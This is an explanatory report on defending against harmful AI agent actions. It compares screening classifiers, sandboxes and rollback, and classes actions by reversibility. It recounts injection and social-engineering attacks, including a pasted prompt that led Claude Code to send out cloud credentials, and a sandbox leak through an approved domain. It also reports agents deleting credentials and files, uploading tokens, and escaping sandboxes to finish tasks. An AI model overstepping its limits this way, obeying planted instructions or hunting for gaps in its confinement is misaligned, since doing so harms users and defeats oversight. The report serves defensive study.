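# Preventing Bad Agent Actions versus Containing Their Consequences

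## How an agent's action is screened, confined and undone

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to act, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Since these requests change real systems, an agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot. The agent can delete a database by mistake, pass a password to an attacker who planted instructions in a web page, or pursue a goal nobody gave it.

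Developers defend against bad agent actions in two ways. Screening judges a proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Containment limits the harm from actions that do run, through confinement and recovery. Confinement sets fixed limits on the files, networks and credentials the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Recovery restores an earlier state or compensates for a change after an action has run. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, use both screening and containment, so the practical choice is how much to rely on each.

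### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

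*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the word "harness" has no single definition, and Bolin uses it interchangeably with "agent". For safety, the important fact is that the agent does not interact with the outside world directly, as *SkVM* (2026) states. Every tool call passes through the harness, so a developer has one place to put a check. But one call can have many effects, because a single command can start a script that changes thousands of files.

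The example throughout is a software company that gives a coding agent three kinds of access. The agent can edit the repository, the version-controlled folder that holds the company's code. It can reach the production database, which holds the live records customers depend on. It can also publish software and send messages to people outside the company.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three incidents from its internal log in which agents with this kind of access went wrong: one deleted branches of a remote repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. The stakes differ widely between the three kinds of access.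 The severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) runs from 0 for overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

### The life of an action

Suppose someone asks the example agent to clear out old test data, and the model proposes a command that would delete customer records from the production database. The command is still only text, so the records are intact, and stopping it takes a little time.

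The harness then screens the command by comparing it with fixed rules, passing it to a classifier (here, a second model that sorts actions into dangerous and harmless) or showing it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses the first two. Its rules let the agent read files and edit the project freely, and a classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. After a block, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, and the run continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness stops the model and turns to a person. Anthropic chose this arrangement so that a mistaken block leads to one retry instead of ending the session. The arrangement also gives an agent heading for a harmful result several attempts at it.

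If the command passes screening, the harness runs it, and the outcome depends on confinement. The deletion succeeds if the agent's credential permits writing and fails if it permits only reading. The outcome also depends on which tools the limits cover. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. So an agent whose shell commands are confined to one folder might still delete the records through a separate database tool.

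Once the records are gone, the harm can grow, because other programs read the damaged database and the agent bases further steps on it. Someone has to notice the damage before anyone can repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically followed much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

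The study cannot show how often recovery works in general. Its sample contains only failures, so runs in which an agent caught and repaired its error would mostly be missing. Most of the tasks were also research questions with few lasting effects on outside systems, and a language model did the annotation. However, the study shows that an agent's own log can contain evidence of an error for most of a run without the agent repairing it, which matters for any design that relies on undoing mistakes later.

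Recovery is the last step. A rollback returns a system to a snapshot, a saved copy of its earlier state. A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets a change without erasing it. The options depend on where the action took effect. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can easily reverse a bad edit to the repository. But Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* warns that these copies do not cover remote databases, outside services or deployments. The company can restore the deleted customer records only if it keeps its own backups.

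Restoring an agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on the world. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. They point out that, in current rollback frameworks, a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

Messages and publications are even harder to undo. If the agent emails the customer records to a stranger, no rollback can reverse the disclosure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that reverting a local file does not retract a software release. It recommends demanding more evidence and independent review before running actions that are harder to repair.

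### Why a sandbox fits neither label neatly

A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, which an engineer sets up before the agent starts work. It prevents the agent from affecting anything outside that environment. If the sandbox offers no route to the production database, the agent cannot delete the records there, even if an attacker persuades it to try. Actions inside the sandbox still run, and the sandbox only limits the damage they do.

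Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows both the value and the limits of confinement. Its code runs in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user chooses and almost nothing else on the computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a compromised model could still damage what is in that folder. In the example deployment, a sandbox around the repository would protect the database but not the source files inside it, so the company needs a snapshot to restore a ruined file.

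Sandboxes also determine where screening happens. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two settings in Codex. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask first. In the standard configuration, the agent works inside its folder without asking but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Expanding the sandbox therefore also removes approval checks.

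It still makes sense to count the sandbox as containment, because it doesn't depend on judging whether a particular action is wise. Screening depends on judging what a command does and whether the user wanted it, and that judgement can be right for one command and wrong for the next. The sandbox applies the same limits to every command. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, so nobody can steal them from there, whether the threat comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Sandboxes do fail, but through faulty software or settings that permit too much.

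### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and expected loss

Two numbers describe how well a screen works: the miss rate (or false-negative rate), which is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate), which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

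Developers can usually miss fewer bad actions by accepting more blocks on harmless ones, and vice versa. A stricter first stage of the same classifier, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session would be interrupted needlessly dozens of times.

A simple formula connects screening with containment:

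*expected loss = number of harmful actions proposed × share that passes screening × average harm left after containment*

The expected harm from an agent's bad actions is the number it attempts, times the share that screening misses, times the average damage from each one missed. This refines Anthropic's description of risk as having two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The first two factors together give the number of failures, and the third gives the damage per failure. Better training lowers the first factor, better screening lowers the second, and tighter limits or faster recovery lower the third.

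In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that people reviewing permission prompts missed 86% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier missed 11% of the same commands. If those rates held in the example deployment and nothing else changed, replacing the human reviewer with the classifier would cut the expected loss to about an eighth. The company could achieve the same reduction by keeping the human reviewer and cutting the average remaining harm to an eighth. By this calculation, the two changes are equally effective, so it makes sense for the company to choose whichever costs less.

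That conclusion assumes that the factors do not depend on one another, since multiplying their averages can otherwise give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent proposes 100 harmful actions in a year. After containment, 90 of them would each cost $1,000 and the other 10 would each cost $100,000, for an average of $10,900. Multiplying the 100 actions by a 10% miss rate and the average harm gives an expected loss of $109,000. With the same miss rate and average harm, the real loss is $10,000 if the ten missed actions are all $1,000 ones, and $1 million if they are the ten $100,000 ones.

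There are reasons to expect some dependence. Anthropic found that in most of its classifier's misses, the classifier had correctly recognised a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The misses therefore include serious actions. Screening can also affect the number of harmful actions an agent proposes, since a blocked agent may try another route.

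The factors also affect each other through people's behavior. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that if mistakes became easy to undo, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to pay attention. Stronger recovery would then raise the miss rate. Anthropic presents a similar trade-off as a benefit, writing that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight.

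Averaging the harm over only the actions that pass screening would remove the problem of harmful misses, but estimating that average requires records of real misses, which are scarce. The formula also omits false alarms, which cause lost work that a company has to weigh separately.

### Where the contrast comes from

Database engineers have long worked with reversible changes. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A commit makes them permanent and a rollback discards them. Computer security traditionally refused any access that nobody had authorised in advance. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, combined the two approaches in what he called "optimistic" access control. His system allowed access on the assumption that it was legitimate, and supported audit and recovery when it was not. He proposed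 this because security systems rarely take account of the risks of *not* granting access, that is, the harm a false alarm can do.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, applied this thinking to language models. They contrasted "pre-facto validation", in which a person checks a proposed action, with "post-facto validation", in which the person checks its result. They argued that because code is notoriously hard to understand, judging what an action did is often much easier than predicting what it will do. To make post-facto validation safe, they proposed an undo feature and, for actions that nobody can undo, "damage confinement" through restricted permissions.

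The running example from Patil and colleagues shows how much depends on the second safeguard. A user asks an assistant to email the boss, and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. Undo is of little use once the recipient has read the message. Permission to read mail but not send it would have helped, but it would also have kept the assistant from doing what the user asked. Patil and colleagues concede that checking afterwards is not always better. They write that it makes sense to taste a cake instead of checking the recipe, but that for an audit report one might prefer to check the process.

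Later proposals tend to include both strategies. Chan and colleagues list rollbacks and "oversight layers", which can reject an agent's action, and note that no rollback can undo physical harm. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) has an independent validator check every action before it runs. It also saves the system's state before destructive actions, so that a user can reverse any that the validator wrongly allowed.

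In May 2026 Anthropic drew on experience with its own products to distinguish supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. Human supervision had disappointed the company because users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic put most of its engineering effort into access boundaries instead, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too. It uses "containment" only for those boundaries, which corresponds to confinement in the terms above. Patil and colleagues' proposal, which pairs undo with damage confinement, also covers recovery.

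## Deciding which threats each strategy must meet

An agent can delete customer records because it misread a request, because an attacker planted an instruction in a web page, or because the user wants them gone. The damage is the same in each case, but a safeguard that stops one of these deletions may not stop another.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it makes an honest mistake, it is overeager, an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, or it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. A company also has to plan for two cases in which the agent does nothing unusual. An ordinary command can have harmful effects that are not apparent from its text, and the user can be malicious or deceived. *MATRA* (2026), a risk analysis of the agent system OpenClaw, argues that accidents should be treated as rigorously as attacks once a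 system can act on its own.

### Honest mistakes

In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads a bare tilde as the name of that directory. Another wiped a drive because its command contained malformed quotation marks.

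Screening has a fair chance of catching errors like these because they are visible in the command. It has more trouble when the agent is mistaken about the system. In a case from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was well formed, but whether it was right depended on who owned the job. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it cannot determine whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. It can still block the deletion, as Anthropic designed it to, because the user never named that job.

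Confinement stops mistakes that fall outside the permitted area. Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Most of the rest concerned files the agent was supposed to be able to edit, which a sandbox does not protect.

Recovery suits honest mistakes well, because the agent is not trying to hide the damage or destroy the backups. In 83% of the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately. Even so, 40% of the reports with a known outcome describe permanent loss, often because no backup existed. Both figures come from people who chose to complain in public, so the figures probably overstate how often users notice damage and how often it is permanent.

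### Overeager actions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user has not authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads data from a listed sensitive location. In one test, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four coding agents in this example deleted the credentials.

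Screening is difficult because users rarely say what is off limits. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. A screen that reads the same vague request also lacks this information, which helps explain why Anthropic's classifier misses about one overeager action in six.

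Asking the user supplies the missing information, and whether an agent asks depends largely on its harness. Under OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Under three more permissive harnesses, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Screening also works better when an action's destination reveals the problem. Anthropic reports that one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

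Confinement can remove temptations unrelated to the task. An agent that meets a login error may search the computer for other credentials, but it will find none if the sandbox contains none. The credentials file in the tidied folder would be inside any sandbox, however, so only a snapshot of the whole folder would bring it back. Zhong and colleagues point out that developers often tell Git, the usual version-control system, to ignore sensitive files, so Git may not have a copy. A snapshot would not have helped if the agent had published the report.

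### Ordinary commands with hidden effects

Suppose the example company's agent runs "cargo build", the standard command for compiling Rust programs. The program depends on an outside package that an attacker has tampered with. During the build, a script in the package reads the developer's SSH key, which grants access to other machines, and changes the developer's shell settings. In this scenario from Zhong and colleagues, neither the user nor the agent has done anything wrong, and an approval prompt would show only a routine build command.

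Anthropic's classifier partly deals with disguised commands by checking the contents of any script that the agent writes and then runs. But a build script that arrives inside a package never appears in the agent's tool calls. By default, auto mode also lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, which gives no protection if one of them is malicious. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, describes a package whose instructions include fetching some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper then sends all the data it can find to an attacker. He is not sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

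Confinement does better because it restricts what a command can do, however the command is worded. Zhong and colleagues note that a filter on the deletion command "rm" fails if the agent deletes the file through Python, whereas a rule on the file itself applies to every program. If a sandbox has no SSH key and no network access, a build script running inside it can't steal the key or send data out. But sandboxes often break legitimate builds, and many harnesses then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, which removes the protection if the developer accepts.

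Afterwards, the company can restore the shell settings from a snapshot, but it cannot undo the exposure of the key. It can cancel the key and issue a new one, a compensating action that prevents further use of the old key. It cannot take back anything the attacker copied before then.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as hidden text in an email it has to summarise. One poisoned web page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker does not need to know who the victims are.

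Auto mode screens for injection at two points. A detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans incoming content and adds a warning for the agent if the content looks suspicious. The classifier then judges the agent's next action without having read the planted text. If the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the action because the user never asked for it. An attack therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and still produce an action that looks like something the user wanted.

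Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this arrangement in July 2026. The firm used 72 injection scenarios kept from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without the screen, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, which screens actions, and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode.

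These results are better evidence about the Claude models than about the screen. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The Codex figures are more informative about screening, which cut successful attacks there by about 70%. Repeated runs of one scenario are also much alike, so they add little evidence about new attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with up to about 4% of new scenarios working. The firm had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used its own browser connection instead of the companies' products. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

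Better evidence for the screen comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic tested several models on 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts each. Against Claude Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. For Opus 5, the rate fell from 3.7% to zero. This was an internal test, though, and Willison responded to the Trajectory Labs result by asking for more independent confirmation. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

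An attack that gets past preventive defenses can use everything the agent can use. *MATRA* therefore recommends relying mainly on architectural limits, such as restricted network access, a short list of permitted tools and read-only database accounts. These limits also have gaps. For example, Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic closed the gap by checking whose key each request carries.

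Recovery from a prompt injection is often late or impossible. According to Anthropic, the log of a data theft shows only a successful, authorised request, so nothing prompts anyone to investigate. If the injected text has entered the agent's long-term memory, it will load again each time the agent starts. Restoring the company's files without also restoring the memory therefore leaves the company open to a second attack.

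### Malicious and deceived users

During an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The employee received what looked like a colleague's email asking for help running something, with the prompt ready to paste. Most of the prompt described routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

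A check anchored on the user's intent compares the agent's action with what the user asked for. In an ordinary injection the two differ, because the instruction to steal sits in a file or web page. Here the instruction was in the user's own message, so the action matched the request. The conversation did not show that someone else had written the prompt or that the employee did not understand it, the two facts that would have exposed the attack. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result shows how reliably that attack worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

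Anthropic concludes that only confinement works in this situation, with network limits that block the upload and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach. That is a little too strong, because a screen can also enforce rules that apply regardless of intent. By August 2026 Anthropic had given auto mode a category of "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve even when the user asks, including sending secrets to an outside service. Such a rule might have stopped the theft if the classifier had recognised that the encoded upload contained credentials. It would not stop a malicious user, who can switch to another mode or run the command by hand.

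The model itself may refuse a malicious request. In a test for the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave the model 61 requests that broke its usage policy, such as requests for malware, and ran each 10 times in Claude Code without extra safeguards. The model refused 89% of the time, so a user who keeps trying could expect roughly one attempt in nine to get past it.

Confinement and recovery protect against a malicious user only if someone else controls them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that stages an agent's changes until the user accepts them. This protects an honest user from a bad agent, but a malicious user could accept harmful changes. The example company should therefore have an administrator set the network limits and keep the database backups where the developer cannot delete them.

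### A misaligned model

A misaligned model is the hardest threat to plan for because people have the least experience with it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see misaligned behavior in practice, though it tests each new model for it. Anthropic has seen models escape a sandbox to finish a task and, rarely, get around other restrictions to reach a user's goal, but its monitoring of Opus 5 found no overtly malicious actions.

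Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A model that conceals its motives can therefore still fail the check if its action breaks a rule, but a plan whose steps each look harmless could pass. Anthropic suggests also monitoring the model's written reasoning, which might reveal the intention behind those steps.

Confinement restricts an agent whatever its motives, but a misaligned model could search for gaps in it, and a more capable model would find more of them. A misaligned model could also sabotage recovery. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, so a company that relies on it could lose both its files and the means of restoring them. Even a perfect rollback would restart the same model with the same goal.

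| Threat | What screening can see | What confinement blocks | What recovery can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Malformed commands and targets the user never named, but not the agent's false beliefs | Damage outside the permitted area | Most changes to files and records, if a backup exists |
| Overeager action | The dangerous action, but often not whether the user consented | Use of credentials and systems the task does not need | Deleted or altered files, but not publications |
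| Ordinary command with hidden effects | Little beyond a harmless-looking command | Access to secrets and the network, whichever program tries | Altered files; a stolen key needs replacing |
| Prompt injection | Suspicious content, and actions the user did not ask for | Anything beyond the agent's permissions, but not misuse of approved channels | Altered files and memory, if someone notices |
| Malicious or deceived user | Little that conflicts with the request, apart from actions under a fixed ban | Forbidden files and destinations, if the user cannot change the limits | Lost data, if the user cannot delete the backups |
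| Misaligned model | Openly harmful actions, but not always a plan of harmless steps | Anything out of reach, unless the model finds a gap | Lost data, if the backups are out of reach, but not the model's goal |

### Catastrophic harm

For most of these threats, a company can accept some bad actions because it can repair the results. But recovery does little to reduce the harm when a single action could spread dangerous information, give away a powerful AI model or injure people. The company has to make sure such an action never succeeds. Confinement then has to serve as prevention, by putting the harmful result out of the agent's reach from the start.

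Dangerous information is the clearest example. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. If the methods leaked, nobody could recall them, and defenders would have to replace the vulnerable cryptography wherever it is used. Both companies are hurrying to replace it in their own systems and still expect this to take until the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives defenders time to make the change, but other researchers may find the same weaknesses.

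The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is just as hard to reverse. A thief who has a copy can run it and share it, and deleting the original would not stop that. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it requires two people to authorise access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit relies on the weights being large. At one megabyte per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. A password or a short description of a cryptographic attack would leave instantly at that speed, so small secrets need a stricter limit, such as blocking all outside connections or keeping every copy out of the agent's reach.

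Physical injury also cannot be undone, as Chan and colleagues noted. If an agent controls a machine, a fixed limit on the machine's speed or force applies no matter what command the agent sends.

The argument for confinement is stronger when the danger comes from a capable adversary, whether a human attacker or a misaligned model. A company can estimate its losses from random errors using their average rate, but an adversary can try again, learn from each failure and concentrate on whatever works. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the expected number would have been about 27, so the successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. An attacker who finds such a weak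 point can keep using it. With probes switched on, the attacker still broke four scenarios.

Anthropic rightly calls this a permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the system they face and risk detection with every attempt. However, one success may be enough when the harm is catastrophic, and an adversary can also choose the target. In the earlier example of 100 harmful actions, an adversary would try to get the ten most damaging ones through, whereas random errors would let through exactly those ten only by very bad luck.

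An adversary will also look for gaps in confinement, as the leak through Claude Cowork's approved connection shows. Removing a capability altogether is therefore safer than allowing it under conditions, because an agent with no route to the model weights, for example, cannot misuse one. But some work requires access to dangerous material, and confinement cannot remove that risk without stopping the work. Requiring two people to authorise access, as Anthropic does for its weights, adds a screening step before anyone can reach the material.

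## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Recovery can replace prevention only when someone can undo the action, so a company has to sort its agent's actions that way before deciding how to guard each one. Database researchers faced this problem decades before language models, and recent proposals for agents mostly refine their answer.

### Actions that no system can take back

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions in a transaction into three kinds. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. "Protected" actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction fails. "Real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser, are permanent once they happen.

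For a protected action, the system logs the old value and undoes a transaction by working back through the log. Restoring an old value can't reverse a real action, so the system records the intended action and performs it only when the transaction commits. A harness could treat an agent's outgoing email this way, holding every message until someone accepts the whole task, so that no email goes out if the task fails.

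Deferral doesn't work when a task needs answers from outside along the way. Gray describes a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for one trip. The airline or hotel treats each booking as final, so if the customer cancels, the travel agent has to reverse it with a second transaction. Gray called these "compensating transactions" and proposed that the system record the right one at the time of each booking. If all else failed, the system could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

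*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a related difficulty in systems that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100, and the bank's computer then crashes and restarts from a copy saved before the withdrawal. The account shows the full balance again, but the customer still has the cash. Because a rollback can't undo effects outside the system, the system must save enough information to recreate the withdrawal before releasing the cash. Solving this problem, known as the output-commit problem, delays output because it has to wait for the save.

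In crash recovery, the output is usually correct, so the system can release it as soon as the data is safely stored. An agent's output may be wrong, and saving the agent's state does not reveal the error. If an email is addressed to the wrong customer, a person or a program has to catch the mistake before the email is sent. The harness can delay an irreversible action, but the delay is useful only if a person or a program screens the action in the meantime.

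*Cordon* (2026), a transaction design for agents, divides actions much as Gray did. A transaction can restore local files and settings to their earlier state. Messages, network requests and even the agent's final answer to the user need a separate decision before they are released, because other people can see them after that.

### The five reversibility classes

Gray's categories don't distinguish changes the agent can reverse from changes only an administrator can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes that do, and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each.

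| Class | Name | Definition | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
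| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without authorisation |

R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking, so its three conditions matter most. First, there is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the action. Second, the actor already has the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting customer records could meet the first condition if an audit log listed every deleted record, and still fail the other two.

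If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and any call the classifier does not recognise gets R4. A harness can lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but it has to confirm the save before the edit runs. Saving a copy does not lower the class of a disclosure.

The classes assume that a call does what was requested. In the scenario from Zhong and colleagues, a routine build command runs a tampered script, yet it would get the same class as an ordinary build. The sorting therefore helps when an action's effects are known but offers little protection against hidden effects.

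Reversibility also differs from severity. Overwriting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but ranks lowest on Anthropic's severity scale, while a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as an addition to severity ratings. A company needs both so that it doesn't interrupt a developer every time an agent permanently deletes a worthless file.

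Researchers disagree about which actions can be compensated for and which are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes a mistaken notification as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Whether a correction is enough depends on the mistake, since it can fix a wrong meeting time but can't make a stranger forget a customer list. A harness usually can't determine in advance which kind of mistake an email will contain, so R4 is the safer class for email to outsiders.

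### Classifying the example deployment's actions

The classes below apply the definitions to the example software company. The classes for Git commits, new tables and unprotected database changes match the registry that Waghmare and Sufi built for common tools. The others are judgements based on the definitions.

| Action | Usual class | What changes the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | R0 | R4 once the agent has read company data, unless the site is on an approved list |
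| Edit a file in the repository | R1, with a saved copy | R4 if the old text exists nowhere else |
| Make a local Git commit, which records a version of the code | R1 | The usual undo loses information if the commit completes a merge |
| Create a table in the database | R2 | R4 if deleting the table would destroy data that exists nowhere else |
| Delete customer records | R4, without a backup | R3 if an administrator must restore them; R1 if the agent can restore them exactly and no outsider has acted on the loss |
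| Give a contractor access to the database | R3 | R4 once the contractor has read confidential records |
| Send an email | R4, to an outsider | R2 to a colleague, if a correction is enough; R1 as an unsent draft |
| Publish a software release | R4 | R0 as a dry run, which only previews the release |

The table includes fetching a web page because reading can leak information. If an attacker gets the agent to fetch an address that contains a stolen password, the attacker's server receives the password with the request. A database query that begins with SELECT, the standard command for reading data, can also call a function that changes data, so checking the first word of a query is not enough to show that it is harmless.

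The difference between R1 and R2 can be very small, as with the new table. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a widely used database program, and then deleted it, but an empty internal table remained. Most companies would accept this leftover table, but it makes the deletion compensation rather than exact restoration.

Deleting customer records can fall into three classes, depending on the backup. A company that keeps its backups out of the agent's reach to guard against sabotage may find that only an administrator can restore them, which makes the deletion R3. Letting the agent restore backups but not delete them would satisfy the condition about authority, but restoring a backup can erase orders that arrived after it was made.

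Whether closing a tab can be undone depends on the browser and the page, so the action has no single correct class. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab without submitting, and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a richer editor that saved nothing.

### How reliable the labels are

A harness can apply the classes automatically only if each tool has a label. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4 and only 15% in R1. These figures count tools, not calls, so they don't show how often agents act irreversibly. But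 they suggest that a company connecting an agent to outside services should treat an exact undo as the exception.

Many MCP tools already carry labels from their developers. A developer can mark whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, since a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July lists no change to these labels.

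Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools and found 118 disagreements, or about a quarter. The two labels agreed mostly on tools that change nothing. They matched for only 83 of the 178 tools that Waghmare and Sufi class as changing something. Relying on the hints would have let an agent use 20 tools, including 14 in R4, without the approval that the registry requires. It would also have required approval for 41 tools that the registry lets agents use without it.

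Part of the disagreement comes from the translation. The hints cannot express compensation, so the translation could not label any tool R2, and it put every tool that changes things and reaches outside systems in R4. It is also unclear which label is right when the two differ. The registry's labels are drafts, and the only person who reviewed them was Sufi, one of the two authors. He rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, his ratings matched the drafts only 51% of the time.

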